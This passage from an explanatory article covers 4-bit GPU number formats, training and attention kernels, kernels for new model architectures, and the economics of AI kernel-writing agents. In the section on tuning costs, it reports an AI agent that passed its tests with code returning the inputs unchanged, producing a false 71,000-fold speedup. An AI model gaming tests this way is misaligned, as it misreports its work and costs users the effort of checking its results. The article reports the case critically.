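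For NVFP4, the kernel divides 10 by 6 to get 1.667 and rounds that to 1.625, the nearest E4M3 number (taking the tensor's scale as 1). Dividing 10 by 1.625 gives 6.15, which rounds to 6, and 6 × 1.625 is 9.75. The error is 2.5%, compared with 20% for MXFP4.

MXFP4 is more accurate for some numbers. A 3 in the same block stays exactly 3 in MXFP4 but becomes 3.25 in NVFP4. In both formats, the large value causes small values in the block to round to zero. MXFP4 rounds everything up to 0.5 to zero, and NVFP4 everything up to about 0.4.

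Kernel writers also have some freedom in choosing scales. If the largest value is 7, the standard's rule gives an MXFP4 scale of 1 and clips the 7 to 6. NVIDIA's training recipe instead rounds the scale up to 2, which avoids clipping but doubles the gaps between representable numbers.

### Why a BF16 kernel won't do

With block scaling, a matrix multiplication has to add up each block separately and then apply two scales, one from each input:

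$$C = \sum_{\text{blocks } b} s_b^A\, s_b^B \sum_{k \in b} a_k b_k$$

DeepSeek trained its V3 model largely in FP8 in 2024, using H800s, a variant of the H100 whose Tensor Cores kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding FP8 products. To compensate, DeepSeek's kernel moved the running sum to the CUDA cores after every 128 products, then applied the scales and continued the addition there in 32 bits. Blackwell's Tensor Cores apply block scales themselves and produce a 32-bit sum, so kernels for MXFP4 and NVFP4 don't need this workaround, and DeepSeek's work on it was valuable for about one chip generation.

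*MpFA* (Deng, Fang and Dong, 2026) explains that Blackwell's 4-bit instructions take the matrices from shared memory and the scales from tensor memory, so a kernel now has to deliver the two by different routes. The MX standard leaves the memory layout open, so a kernel for another company's chip may have to arrange the same numbers differently.

Training also needs the numbers packed in two directions. A linear layer uses one matrix multiplication in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, for the gradients of its inputs and its weights. Each multiplication sums along a different dimension, and the blocks have to run along that dimension. A BF16 kernel can read one stored matrix by rows or by columns, but a 4-bit kernel usually needs two packed versions, each with its own scales.

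Converting matrices to NVFP4 can take longer than multiplying them. On a B200, multiplying two 4096 × 4096 matrices takes at least 61 microseconds in BF16 and 15 in FP4. If a separate kernel converts both matrices first, it reads each one to find the largest value, reads it again to convert it, and writes the result. If all this traffic goes to main memory, the conversion takes 19 microseconds. The total is then 34 microseconds, which reduces the speedup over BF16 from fourfold to 1.8-fold.

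Fusion avoids most of these trips, because the kernel that produces a matrix can write it out already packed. This is easy with MXFP4, because each scale depends on only 32 numbers. With NVFP4, the kernel can't finish packing until the largest value in the whole tensor is available. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (Hu, 2026) removes this wait by replacing the tensor-wide scale with separate scales for each tile's rows and columns, which the kernel applies after the multiplication.

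Hu's tests show how much of the speedup came from NVIDIA's chip and library and how much came from better kernels. On the same type of GPU, an 8-billion-parameter model trained at 18,800 tokens per second in BF16, 27,600 with NVIDIA's NVFP4 library and 37,900 with Hu's fastest kernels. The new format and its standard library multiplied training speed by 1.47, and the custom kernels multiplied it by a further 1.37.

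Part of the second factor comes with a higher training loss (a measure of prediction error). Hu's MXFP4 version, which was almost as fast as the best one, ended with a loss 2.11% above BF16's, and the library version ended 1.34% above it. Keeping the last four blocks of the model in BF16 reduced the gap to 0.87% and lowered speed by only 2%.

### Rotations and random rounding

Kernels for 4-bit training also have to limit the harm from rounding. One technique deals with unusually large values, or outliers, by mixing each group of numbers with a Hadamard matrix, a grid of positive and negative ones divided by the square root of its width. If one number in a group of 16 is 10 and the rest are zero, the mixed group has 16 numbers of size 2.5, which share a scale much more comfortably. Applying matching rotations to both inputs leaves the exact product unchanged, since

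$$(AH)(H^TB) = AB$$

Another technique is stochastic rounding. Ordinary rounding always turns a gradient that scales to 0.1 into zero, so the model never learns from it. Stochastic rounding turns it into 0.5 one time in five and zero otherwise, so the average is correct. NVIDIA uses this only for gradients, because it adds error elsewhere. In tests on a 1.2-billion-parameter model, applying it to weights or activations (the layer's inputs) made training diverge, with the loss rising instead of falling.

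NVIDIA's 2025 recipe combines both techniques with one scale for each 16 by 16 block of weights, so that the forward and backward passes use the same rounded weights. It also keeps about 15% of the linear layers in higher precision.

*What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) improves the recipe on the same hardware and in the same format. The new version goes back to blocks along one dimension and packs the weights again for the backward pass. It rotates groups of 128 numbers instead of 16, in both backward multiplications instead of one, and replaces stochastic rounding with a more accurate method. A kernel that fuses the 2025 steps would need rewriting to perform the new ones.

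Engineers may also have to wait to learn which recipe is worth writing a fast kernel for. Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and that weaker recipes often looked better early on.

### How well 4-bit training works

The largest test so far is NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a 550-billion-parameter model trained mainly in NVFP4 on 20 trillion tokens. To estimate how much NVFP4 reduced accuracy, NVIDIA switched copies of the partly trained model to BF16 at three points and trained each for another 74 billion tokens. The gap in loss averaged less than 0.4%. This may understate the effect, because the copies had already done most of their training in 4 bits.

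| Model | Training tokens | Loss above the baseline | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12B, NVIDIA's 2025 recipe | 10 trillion | about 1.5% | FP8 |
| 8B, Agrusa and colleagues | 1 trillion | under 1.2% | BF16 |
| 30B, Agrusa and colleagues | 1 trillion | under 0.81% | BF16 |
| 550B, Nemotron 3 Ultra | 20 trillion | under 0.4% | BF16 for the last stretch only |

The differences in loss have had little effect on most benchmark scores. NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 62.62% after FP8 training. Its coding average, however, was almost three points lower.

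None of these models used 4 bits throughout. Nemotron 3 Ultra kept its last 16 layers, its attention projections and several other parts in higher precision. When Agrusa and colleagues put every linear layer of the 8-billion-parameter model in NVFP4, training diverged after 300 billion tokens.

Lower precision can also require more training steps, which offsets some of the speed gain. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4*, trained a 20-billion-parameter model at AMD to within 0.007 of the BF16 loss. It needed 5% more steps than BF16 to reach a set target, or 20% more without a method that stops weights from switching back and forth between neighbouring 4-bit values. If faster kernels doubled the speed of each step, training would be 1.9 times as fast overall with that method and 1.7 times as fast without it. The team simulated MXFP4 on chips that lack 4-bit arithmetic,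 so the experiment tested accuracy, not speed.

Running a finished model in 4 bits is easier. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares the Super model in BF16 and NVFP4 on 13 benchmarks. Both versions scored 52.2% on SWE-Bench Verified, which tests whether a model can repair real software. The NVFP4 version scored 2.4 points lower on Terminal-Bench and 1.9 points higher on GDPval, a test of professional tasks.

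### New formats on old chips

Small formats create kernel work even on chips that can't do arithmetic in them. Generating text for a few users is limited by memory bandwidth, and a weight in NVFP4 takes 4.5 bits instead of 16. If reading weights took all the time, generation would be up to 3.6 times as fast, whether or not the chip has 4-bit arithmetic. But on a chip without it, a kernel must unpack the weights as they arrive.

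DeepSeek stores the expert weights of its V4 model in MXFP4, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that these convert to FP8 without loss. AMD's older MI250 has neither FP4 nor FP8 matrix units. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes custom kernels for running a version of the model on the MI250, and reports that unpacking, scale handling and small batches all added to the time spent reading memory.

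The same approach can help training. *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* (2026) describes kernels that store activations and send them between GPUs in MXFP4, then convert them to FP8 for the arithmetic. These kernels raised the training speed of a 671-billion-parameter model by 12.5% on GPUs from the H100's generation.

### Attention in 4 bits

Faster low-precision arithmetic can yield only a small speedup in attention. On a B200, attention's softmax already takes as long as its two matrix multiplications in BF16, and using fewer bits speeds up only the multiplications.

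Deng and colleagues measured a kernel on texts of 64,000 tokens. In BF16, each tile took 1,707 cycles, including 1,024 for the multiplications. Using NVFP4 for the first multiplication and FP8 for the second cut the multiplications to 384 cycles, but the whole tile still took 1,235. The kernel therefore ran only 1.38 times as fast, although its multiplications ran 2.7 times as fast.

They then halved the bits in the second multiplication from eight to four. The kernel slowed to 0.87 times the speed of BF16, although the change should have made it faster still. The second multiplication uses the softmax's output, which the kernel has only just computed. To convert that output to NVFP4, the kernel has to find the largest of every 16 weights, create a scale, and move the weights from tensor memory to shared memory. The scales also need space in tensor memory, which is already full. FP8 needs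 none of this, because the instruction can read FP8 weights directly from tensor memory.

Hu's second paper, *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026), describes a way to produce the 4-bit weights with less computation. Softmax weights are never negative, so E2M1 offers only eight possible values for each one. Computing an accurate exponential is wasted work if the kernel then rounds it to one of eight values. Hu's kernel instead applies a linear function to each score and rounds the result directly to E2M1, using MXFP4's power-of-two scales. It adds up the rounded weights to get the softmax's denominator, so the weights still sum to 1.

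In one test on a GB200, an earlier all-NVFP4 kernel ran at 0.86 times the speed of BF16, and Hu's kernel ran at 1.78 times. On the most favourable shape, Hu's reached 2.13 times, about half of the fourfold gain in arithmetic speed.

Faster softmax would not close the rest of the gap. Hu replaced the softmax weights with a fixed tile, which removes nearly all the work of computing them but gives wrong answers, and saved only 5%. The main obstacle is tensor memory. Two tiles of scores and two of outputs fill it, so the next multiplication has to wait for space. The B300's 4-bit arithmetic is 1.5 times as fast as the GB200's, but its tensor memory is no larger. Hu's best times on the B300 were only 6 to 8% shorter than on the GB200 for texts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, and slightly longer for texts of 32,000.

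The speedup also reduces accuracy. On random inputs, the similarity between the kernel's output and the BF16 output averaged 0.944, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.990 for a published kernel that uses FP8 in the second multiplication.

In training, every run that used MXFP4 for the second multiplication diverged. In one, the loss jumped from 7.0 to 16.3 within 25 updates. Hu went back to FP8 for that multiplication, and also had to choose between its two layouts, E4M3 and E5M2. In one failing run, E4M3 had turned about 97% of an important set of gradients into zeros, while E5M2 lost only about 14%.

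The core of Hu's backward kernel ran 1.4 times as fast as BF16, but preparing the gradients in E5M2 took up all the time saved. A complete training update for an 8-billion-parameter model, with NVFP4 in the attention projections too, was at most 1.14 times as fast. On 64 GPUs, the method processed 11% more tokens per second but finished with a validation loss 3.9% above BF16. Using 4 bits in the linear layers brings more speed for a smaller loss of accuracy.

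AMD's engineers got much closer to the hardware's limit. Wu, Korhonen and Carabano Bravo (2026), in *Fused-Softmax for efficient quantized attention*, calculated the cycles per tile on AMD's MI355X:

| Format | Multiplications | Ordinary softmax work | Measured speed of the new kernel, relative to BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 | 2,048 | 2,304 | 2.1 |
| FP6 | 1,024 | 2,304 | 2.8 |
| FP4 | 1,024 | 2,304 | 3.2 |

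Going below 8 bits would gain almost nothing with an ordinary softmax, because the softmax would take longer than the multiplications in every row. Wu and colleagues moved much of the softmax onto the matrix units. For example, a kernel can add up a row of weights by multiplying it by a column of ones. They also approximated the exponential with a straight-line formula that they could build into the first multiplication.

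AMD used these kernels in MLPerf, an industry benchmark, where a video model ran 1.7 times as fast as in the previous round on the same system. Low-precision attention contributed most to that improvement. The MI355X already supported the necessary arithmetic, but its users got the benefit only when someone redesigned the softmax.

### How many halvings are left

Dettmers counts 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic among the one-off features that chipmakers have used up. The numbers mostly support him. Going from 16 bits to 4 took two halvings, each of which doubled the arithmetic rate on the GB200. Only two more halvings are possible, to 2 bits and then to 1, so even if each doubled the rate, it would only quadruple. Memory use would shrink by less, because the scales don't shrink. With NVFP4's scales, a 4-bit number takes 4.5 bits. A 2-bit number would take 2.5 bits and a 1-bit number 1.5, a third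 of the current size.

The speedup from a narrower number format depends on the chip's design, and halving the bits does not always double the rate. The GB300 runs FP4 three times as fast as FP8 because NVIDIA raised its FP4 rate and left the FP8 rate unchanged. The MI355X runs FP6 and FP4 at the same rate, so going from 6 bits to 4 saves only memory and registers.

Accuracy is the bigger obstacle. In AMD's attention tests, the similarity to BF16 was 0.9984 with 8 bits, 0.9979 with 6 and 0.9787 with 4. The gap from a perfect score of 1 grew only slightly between 8 and 6 bits, but tenfold between 6 and 4. These tests cover one operation on one chip, but 4-bit training runs also diverge unless some layers keep more bits. A 2-bit number has only four possible values, so 2-bit training would probably need far more high-precision layers, each of which reduces the gain.

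However, formats can keep changing without getting smaller. MXFP4 and NVFP4 use the same E2M1 numbers at the same arithmetic rate and differ only in their scales. When NVIDIA trained an 8-billion-parameter model in each format, the MXFP4 run needed 36% more tokens to reach the same loss. Better scales therefore helped about as much as Hu's custom training kernels.

*UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (2026) proposes another such change, which is to use the sign bit of NVFP4's scales as a fifth exponent bit. The scales are always positive, so they don't need a sign bit, and the extra exponent bit would let them cover a wider range without using more memory. NVIDIA does not list this format for Blackwell's Tensor Cores, so using it at full speed would probably require new hardware, and then new kernels.

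New scales and recipes like these could keep creating kernel work for years after formats stop using fewer bits. Amazon's agents found their largest speedups on quantized operations, which suggests that the first kernels for a format can leave much of the available speed unused. But if 4-bit arithmetic is four times as fast as BF16, the format can make compute-bound work at most four times as fast, even with a perfect kernel. Hu's and AMD's kernels recovered part of a speedup that the chips could already deliver.

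## Do new model architectures restart the work?

Unlike a new number format, a new architecture can replace a model's operations, and the new operations have no tuned kernels at first. PyTorch can usually still run the model by breaking each new operation into simple steps and running a generic kernel for each step. This is slow because every step needs a separate launch and sends its results through main memory.

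Libraries often lag behind new architectures. Jaber and Jaber list four features that reached production models before libraries had dedicated kernels for them: RMSNorm; grouped-query attention, in which several sets of queries share the same keys and values; SwiGLU, which uses one set of a layer's outputs to scale another; and rotary embeddings, which record a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers.

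### DeepSeek V4's first 43 days

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026. The model compresses the stored keys and values of earlier tokens and reads only some of them. It also uses a design called mHC, which passes several vectors per token from layer to layer instead of one and mixes them each time. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, this architecture would have run as hundreds of small PyTorch operations, so the company wrote fused kernels to replace most of them.

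*DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) tracks how fast V4 Pro, the larger version of DeepSeek V4, ran with public serving software. All three work on SemiAnalysis's benchmark, now called InferenceX.

| Chip and software | Gain | Time taken | Main sources of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI355X, SGLang | over 100-fold | 26 days | Real kernels in place of PyTorch fallbacks, 4-bit expert weights |
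| B300, SGLang | 3-fold | under a week | A fused expert kernel, experts spread over 4 GPUs instead of 8 |
| B200, vLLM | about 1.7-fold | six weeks | A mix of kernels, 4-bit weights, scheduling and wider spreading of experts |
| GB300, SGLang | no overall figure | about four weeks | Mostly experts spread over 16 GPUs instead of 8, and more workers for prompts |

On release day, the MI355X generated only one or two tokens per second per user, well below reading speed. AMD's engineers replaced the fallbacks one after another, and the first round of fixes brought the largest percentage gain. Kernels for sparse attention and 4-bit expert weights came next. A kernel for mHC, which runs in every layer, then took the chip past NVIDIA's older H200 for the first time, though only at lower speeds per user.

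Shan and colleagues credit almost all of the hundredfold gain to the new kernels. Going from 8-bit to 4-bit weights can at most double the speed of work limited by reading those weights, so it explains little of the gain. Later tests also served up to 1,024 requests at once, which helped total throughput. But the gain was so large mostly because the fallbacks were slow.

NVIDIA's chips gained less because V4 already ran well on them on release day. The B300's main new kernel was DeepSeek's MegaMoE. A model's experts sit on different GPUs, so each layer has to send tokens out, multiply them by the experts' weights and send the results back. MegaMoE divides the experts into small groups and computes one group while the tokens for the next are still travelling. DeepSeek measured a speedup of 1.50 to 1.73 times over good separate kernels for ordinary inference, so the B300's threefold gain probably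 came partly from the new division of work or from a weak starting point. MegaMoE doesn't depend on V4's new attention, and older mixture-of-experts models could have benefited from the same idea.

For the GB300, Shan and colleagues attribute the main improvements since early May to the new arrangement of GPUs, with no change in kernels or precision. They credit a 4-bit MegaMoE kernel with the biggest jump with speculative decoding on. The B200's 1.7-fold gain in tokens per megawatt came entirely from software, but Shan and colleagues do not separate the kernels' share from that of other software changes.

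A new architecture can therefore leave a huge gap on one chip and a modest one on another, depending on who prepared for it. Huawei's Ascend chips also ran DeepSeek's V4 on release day, whereas only NVIDIA's software had been ready for the previous generation, V3 and R1. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* reports that Kimi K3, another large Chinese model, was easier to get running than V4 because its developer, Moonshot, had documented it better and prepared software images in advance. Such preparation shortens the optimization lag users see, but someone still has to write the kernels before release.

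### Linear attention in chunks

Kimi K3 shows why a changed function needs a new kernel. Three of every four attention layers in K3 use a form of linear attention, which drops the softmax. In its simplest form, the output for token *t* is

$$o_t^T = \sum_{i \leq t} (q_t^T k_i)\, v_i^T = q_t^T S_t, \qquad S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^T$$

The *d* × *d* matrix *S* summarizes all the tokens so far. Its size stays the same however long the text is, so the model no longer needs to look back at every earlier key. Unlike FlashAttention, this method changes the model's output, so developers have to train the model with it. A FlashAttention kernel doesn't help either, because it is built around softmax's running maximum and sum.

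The obvious kernel updates *S* one token at a time. For K3's version, SemiAnalysis counts about 7*d*² operations and 8*d*² bytes per token in each attention head (one of several copies of attention that run side by side in a layer). The intensity is only 0.875. A model writing text has to work this way, since each token depends on the one before. When it reads a prompt, however, all the tokens are available at once, and the kernel can process *C* of them together:

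$$O = QS_{\text{in}} + \text{tril}(QK^T)V, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = S_{\text{in}} + K^TV$$

The first term of *O* covers the tokens before the chunk, and the second covers the tokens inside it. The function tril sets the scores for later tokens to zero. The computation now consists of matrix multiplications, which suit the Tensor Cores, and *S* can stay on the chip from one chunk to the next.

K3 adds two complications. Its state fades over time, at a separate rate for each channel. Before storing a new value, the model also subtracts what *S* already returns for that key. Each correction depends on the earlier ones in the chunk, so the kernel has to invert a *C* by *C* matrix. Moonshot's kernels, FlashKDA, perform 12*C*³ + 8*C*²*d* + 6*Cd*² operations per chunk and move about 8*C*² + 22*Cd* bytes. With *d* = 128, this gives:

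| Method | Operations per token | Bytes per token | Intensity | Least time for a million tokens, one head, B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token at a time | 115,000 | 131,000 | 0.875 | 16.4 ms |
| Chunks of 16 | 118,000 | 2,900 | 40 | 0.37 ms |
| Chunks of 64 | 213,000 | 3,300 | 64 | 0.42 ms |

A better one-token kernel could avoid much of that traffic by keeping *S* on the chip, but it would still have to process the tokens in order and leave the Tensor Cores almost idle. Among the chunked versions, the larger chunk has the higher intensity but the longer minimum time, because it moves more data and does more arithmetic. Very small chunks would give the Tensor Cores too little to multiply. The best chunk size depends on the chip as well as the formula.

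Small changes to the formula also require changing the kernel. Gated DeltaNet, an earlier design, decays the whole state at a single rate, whereas K3 has a rate for every channel, so a kernel for one does not compute the other. State-space models such as Mamba also carry a fixed-size state, and chunking can help them too.

### Sparse attention

DeepSeek V4 keeps the softmax but skips most of the text. Many of its layers merge every four tokens into one stored entry. For each new token, a small component called an indexer scores all the entries, and attention reads only those with the highest scores. For a text of one million tokens, V4 Pro scores about 250,000 entries and reads 1,024.

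FlashAttention reads keys in order and uses each tile for many queries. In V4, every token has its own list of entries scattered through memory, so the kernel has to gather them and can't simply share a tile between neighbouring tokens. The design partly makes up for this by using the same entries for all of a token's heads and using each entry as both key and value, so the kernel does more arithmetic per entry it fetches. DeepSeek also had to design the memory layout and the kernel together, for example by padding blocks to line up with the chip's cache lines. Choosing the top entries is another new operation, and a faster kernel for it was still on vLLM's to-do list in June.

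By September, DeepSeek had changed the design again. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that drops V4's more heavily compressed attention layers and lets some layers reuse the keys and values of earlier layers, or even their selections. In the model's second half, later indexers search a shortlist of 16,384 positions instead of the whole text, which reduces scoring work. Sharing keys and values between layers and storing them in 4 bits cut their main store to about a quarter of its size in V4-Flash. Engineers who had spent the spring tuning V4's attention had new functions to tune within five months.

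### Kernels for one model's shapes

An old kernel can fail on a new model even when only the sizes change. NVIDIA's serving program, TensorRT-LLM, had an mHC kernel that worked only for vectors of 4,096 numbers, but V4 Pro uses 7,168. NVIDIA's engineers removed the check that rejected other sizes. For more than a week, the program produced corrupted output on V4 Pro without an error message, until SemiAnalysis supplied a fix.

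The data and AI company Databricks uses a kernel agent to write separate kernels for the exact shapes in a single model. Li, Khudia and Jin, in *Achieving Extreme Efficiency through Specialized GPU Kernel Generation*, report that these kernels ran 1.8 to 5.2 times as fast as vLLM's best on individual operations from Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 122B. Databricks is reporting on its own product and gives no speedup for the whole model. The one operation it describes in detail, a Gated DeltaNet update on a B200, had a speedup of at most 1.6 times. The winning kernel is safe only for four requests at a time with keys and values 128 numbers wide.

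vLLM's developers needed a different set of kernel fixes for each of three models they were preparing for a speed leaderboard. TileRT takes specialization further by compiling a whole model into one continuously running kernel. On a server with eight B200s, it gave a single user 340 tokens per second, three times the best conventional result at the same precision. But changing a model's attention mechanism or how it routes tokens to experts invalidates much of TileRT's schedule. The model tested was already a generation old when SemiAnalysis published the TileRT result in August 2026.

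### Would cheap kernels let other designs compete?

If new designs start out slow, researchers may abandon good ones before anyone writes a fast kernel. Hooker (2020) uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

The main example in Sara Hooker's "The Hardware Lottery" is neural networks, which were held back by the hardware and software available. Most of the necessary algorithms existed by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were badly suited to large matrix multiplications. The favoured AI languages of the time, LISP and Prolog, were made for logical rules and were awkward for neural networks. In 2012, a Google project used 16,000 processor cores to recognize cats. A year later, researchers did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

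Hooker also gives more recent examples. Capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to handle rotated objects better, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs. Removing individual weights from a network compresses it well but leaves zeros in irregular places that standard kernels could not exploit. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about text diffusion, which it says might turn out better than today's transformers but lacks efficient hardware.

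It is hard to know how often this happens because, as Hooker acknowledges, nobody can easily test whether a losing idea would have won on different hardware. Capsule networks, for example, might have failed on different hardware too. Linear attention overcame its early disadvantage, but only because researchers found a way to express it as matrix multiplications.

Kernel agents could help most where the hardware is capable and only the code is missing. *CuBridge* (2026) notes that most variants of attention have no expert-level kernel, and cites earlier tests in which model-written attention kernels were up to 34.9 times slower than optimized ones. Agents have improved since. At a contest at the MLSys 2026 conference, fully autonomous agents from SyFI (2026), a University of Washington team, placed first for Gated DeltaNet kernels and third for DeepSeek's sparse attention. The team's human-assisted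 entry placed second for Gated DeltaNet.

Some operations are still much easier for agents than others. In *AdaExplore* (2026), an agent's kernel for RMSNorm with a fused addition ran 1.75 times as fast as the expert version in FlashInfer, a library of inference kernels. On attention, only 11 of 50 attempts were correct, and the generated kernels scanned all the keys and values twice, which an online softmax avoids. Agents could also learn from published kernels for the contest operations. A researcher with a truly new idea would have no such kernels, and would also need a backward kernel to train the model.

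Even perfect code could not remove the advantage that the hardware gives some designs. A B200's Tensor Cores, which perform matrix multiplication, are thirty times as fast as its CUDA cores, so a compute-bound design that can't use matrix multiplication has a large speed disadvantage. Making kernels easier to produce would let more designs compete, but mainly those that resemble what the chips already do well.

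### Designing the model around the kernel

Designers can avoid slow operations by changing the model, and DeepSeek did this with mHC. Suppose each token has *n* vectors of *d* numbers, stacked in a matrix *X*. In V4, each layer calculates mixing weights *A* from the whole of *X*, then uses them to combine the vectors into the layer's input. The kernel can't start mixing until it has finished calculating *A*, so it has to read *X* again. V4.1-Flash uses the previous layer's weights instead:

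$$A_l X_l \;\rightarrow\; A_{l-1} X_l$$

Those weights are ready when *X* arrives, so one kernel can do everything in a single pass.

| Version | Numbers moved per token | With four vectors |
|---|---|---|
| V4's separate kernels | (4*n* + 4)*d* | 20*d* |
| V4's formula, fused | (3*n* + 2)*d* | 14*d* |
| V4.1-Flash's formula, fused | (2*n* + 2)*d* | 10*d* |

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that fusion alone would have saved 30% of the traffic, and that changing the model raised the saving to 50% with a negligible loss of quality.

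DeepSeek would also like to replace SwiGLU with a function that needs no exponentials or divisions, because the Tensor Cores can stall while waiting for SwiGLU's results. Hardware limits influence expert sizes too. SemiAnalysis calculates that widening each expert's middle layer is the only way a model's designers can make it easier to hide communication behind arithmetic. It believes this is why Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro, MiniMax M3 and several other recent models all use a width of 3,072.

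This pressure makes new architectures less disruptive on the chips they were designed for and more disruptive on other chips. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, Dylan Patel says that DeepSeek shaped V3's experts for Hopper, and V4's for Blackwell and Huawei's chips. He says Google also fits each Gemini model to a TPU generation, and that models fitted this way run poorly on older hardware. If he is right, each generation of chips encourages a new generation of models, and both need kernels.

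Designing for two kinds of chip also means writing code for both. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) reports that DeepSeek released Ascend support for six of its kernel and communication tools in September 2026. In December, the company also released the code it uses to serve V4.1-Flash on those chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

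## How much slow code lies outside the main libraries?

Engineers at DeepSeek, NVIDIA and AMD tuned V4's kernels because so many people would run the model. METR, a research organization that tests what AI models can do, estimates in *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) that leading AI companies spend about five engineer-years optimizing inference for each model architecture. Most programs that use GPUs never get that attention. A chemistry group with its own simulation might have no engineer who can write a kernel.

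This long tail of untuned code includes research projects, scientific models, software for less common chips, and parts of the systems that recommend posts and advertisements. Meta (2026) says its ranking models hash features, group values into ranges and truncate long user histories, and vendor libraries contain none of these operations. An optimization that helps only one company's model is rarely worth adding to a library or a compiler.

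### When tuning pays for itself

Whether anyone tunes a kernel depends on what the work costs and how long the kernel will run. If tuning costs *C* dollars, a GPU-hour costs *p* dollars and the new kernel is *s* times as fast, the work pays for itself after

$$\text{GPU-hours of the old code} = \frac{C}{p\,(1 - 1/s)}$$

If a GPU costs $3 an hour, a 1.5-fold speedup saves $1 for every hour the old code would have run, because it cuts GPU time by a third. This price and those below are illustrative.

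| | Cost | Break-even at 1.5-fold | Break-even at 1.1-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel agent | $50 | 50 GPU-hours | 183 GPU-hours |
| Human expert | $20,000 | 20,000 GPU-hours | 73,000 GPU-hours |

One GPU would have to run the old kernel for more than two years to justify hiring the expert, but only for about two days to justify using the agent. The expert's price is realistic, since *KernelEvolve* estimates that optimizing a kernel for a new platform takes two to eight weeks of expert work. At the $150 an hour that METR (2026) assumes in a study of optimization costs, that work costs $12,000 to $48,000.

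Checking an agent's kernel can cost more than producing it. In the talk *AI Kernel Generation* (AI Engineer, 2025), Natalie Serrino, a co-founder of the inference company Gimlet Labs, describes an apparent 71,000-fold speedup. The agent's code passed its tests by returning the inputs unchanged, as the false ReLU kernel in KernelBench-Verified did. If an engineer spends one hour at $150 looking for such errors, the cost of the $50 run rises to $200 and the break-even point rises from 50 to 200 GPU-hours.

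Some code runs too briefly for even a quick search to save more computing time than it uses. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trains recommenders on AMD chips. Researchers run far more training trials than they keep, so tuning each one is infeasible. A single model can also contain thousands of different matrix shapes. Meta and AMD therefore built a formula that picks tile sizes for a matrix multiplication in microseconds, with a reported accuracy of 93% relative to exhaustive tuning.

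### METR's early measurement

In February 2025, METR measured what agents could do at such prices. It took KernelBench's 250 main tasks, removed 45 that were flawed or easy to cheat on, and added 14 based on newer models such as DeepSeek-V3. Each task was a PyTorch program for inference on one H100.

METR's agent made eight attempts at once. When one finished, the agent picked a starting point for the next from the original code and the attempts so far, taking their speed into account. Most models got 300 attempts per task, costing up to $35. If every attempt was slower than the original, METR counted the speedup as 1, since a user would keep the old code.

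The average speedup was 1.81-fold with OpenAI's o3-mini and 2.01-fold when taking the best kernel from any model. The best results from KernelBench's original tests, which cost less than $1 per task, averaged 1.05-fold. METR calculated that optimizing a program with o3-mini paid for itself after an average of 27 hours on an H100. The formula above gives a similar answer. A 1.81-fold speedup saves 45% of the time, which is worth about $36 over 27 hours at $3 an hour.

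The study's baseline was plain PyTorch, which METR considers more representative of small research groups than of large companies. The results are therefore a reasonable guide to what agents could do for the long tail, but a poor one to what they could do for OpenAI. But some slow code can be sped up without an agent, using the one-line Tensor Core setting from KernelBench-Verified.

Many of the original tasks were also very small. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* later enlarged them to make the timings more informative. The runtime of its ReLU task, for example, rose from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds.

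Later models do much better. *Kernel-Smith* reports average KernelBench speedups of 3.33-fold for Claude Opus 4.6 and 3.70-fold for a model trained specifically to improve kernels, though its tests differed from METR's. Amazon's far more expensive search with Claude Opus 5.5 reached 11.2 times the speed of compiled PyTorch on a different benchmark. The agents in METR's 2025 study could not adapt FlashAttention-2 to new constraints, but by May 2026, agents running Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had written all the code in SyFI's three prize-winning contest entries, including the human-assisted one.

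Code that people have already tuned heavily is still much harder to speed up. In its 2026 study, METR had agents work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, starting from a March 2026 record of under 86 seconds. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no real improvement, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did. METR estimates that people need roughly $2,500 worth of labor for each further 1% improvement, and that agents beat them only on budgets below a threshold of at most $3,000. The speedrun involves the whole training program, so this is only indirect evidence about kernels. Still, $35 had bought a far larger improvement on untuned PyTorch code, with much weaker models.

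### Meta's recommenders

KernelEvolve, Meta's kernel agent, has to handle many different models, operations and chips. Meta's advertising systems include more than 1,500 ranking models and over 200 operations for preparing data. They run on NVIDIA and AMD GPUs and on MTIA, Meta's own accelerator.

KernelEvolve arranges its attempts in a tree. It scores each kernel by its speedup over compiled PyTorch, or gives it zero if its output is wrong. The system picks promising kernels and prompts a language model to change them, supplying profiler results and relevant documentation. A new attempt can build on its parent, draw on related attempts or start from scratch. The documentation is essential for the MTIA chip, because public language models were not trained on any code for it.

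Meta reports speedups of 1.25 to 17 times over PyTorch for individual kernels. The size of the gain depends partly on how good the existing libraries are. For one convolution, KernelEvolve's kernels beat a well-optimized PyTorch workaround by these factors:

| Chip | Speedup |
|---|---|
| AMD MI350 | 1.06 |
| AMD MI300 | 1.25 |
| NVIDIA A100 | 1.35 |
| NVIDIA H100 | 1.62 |
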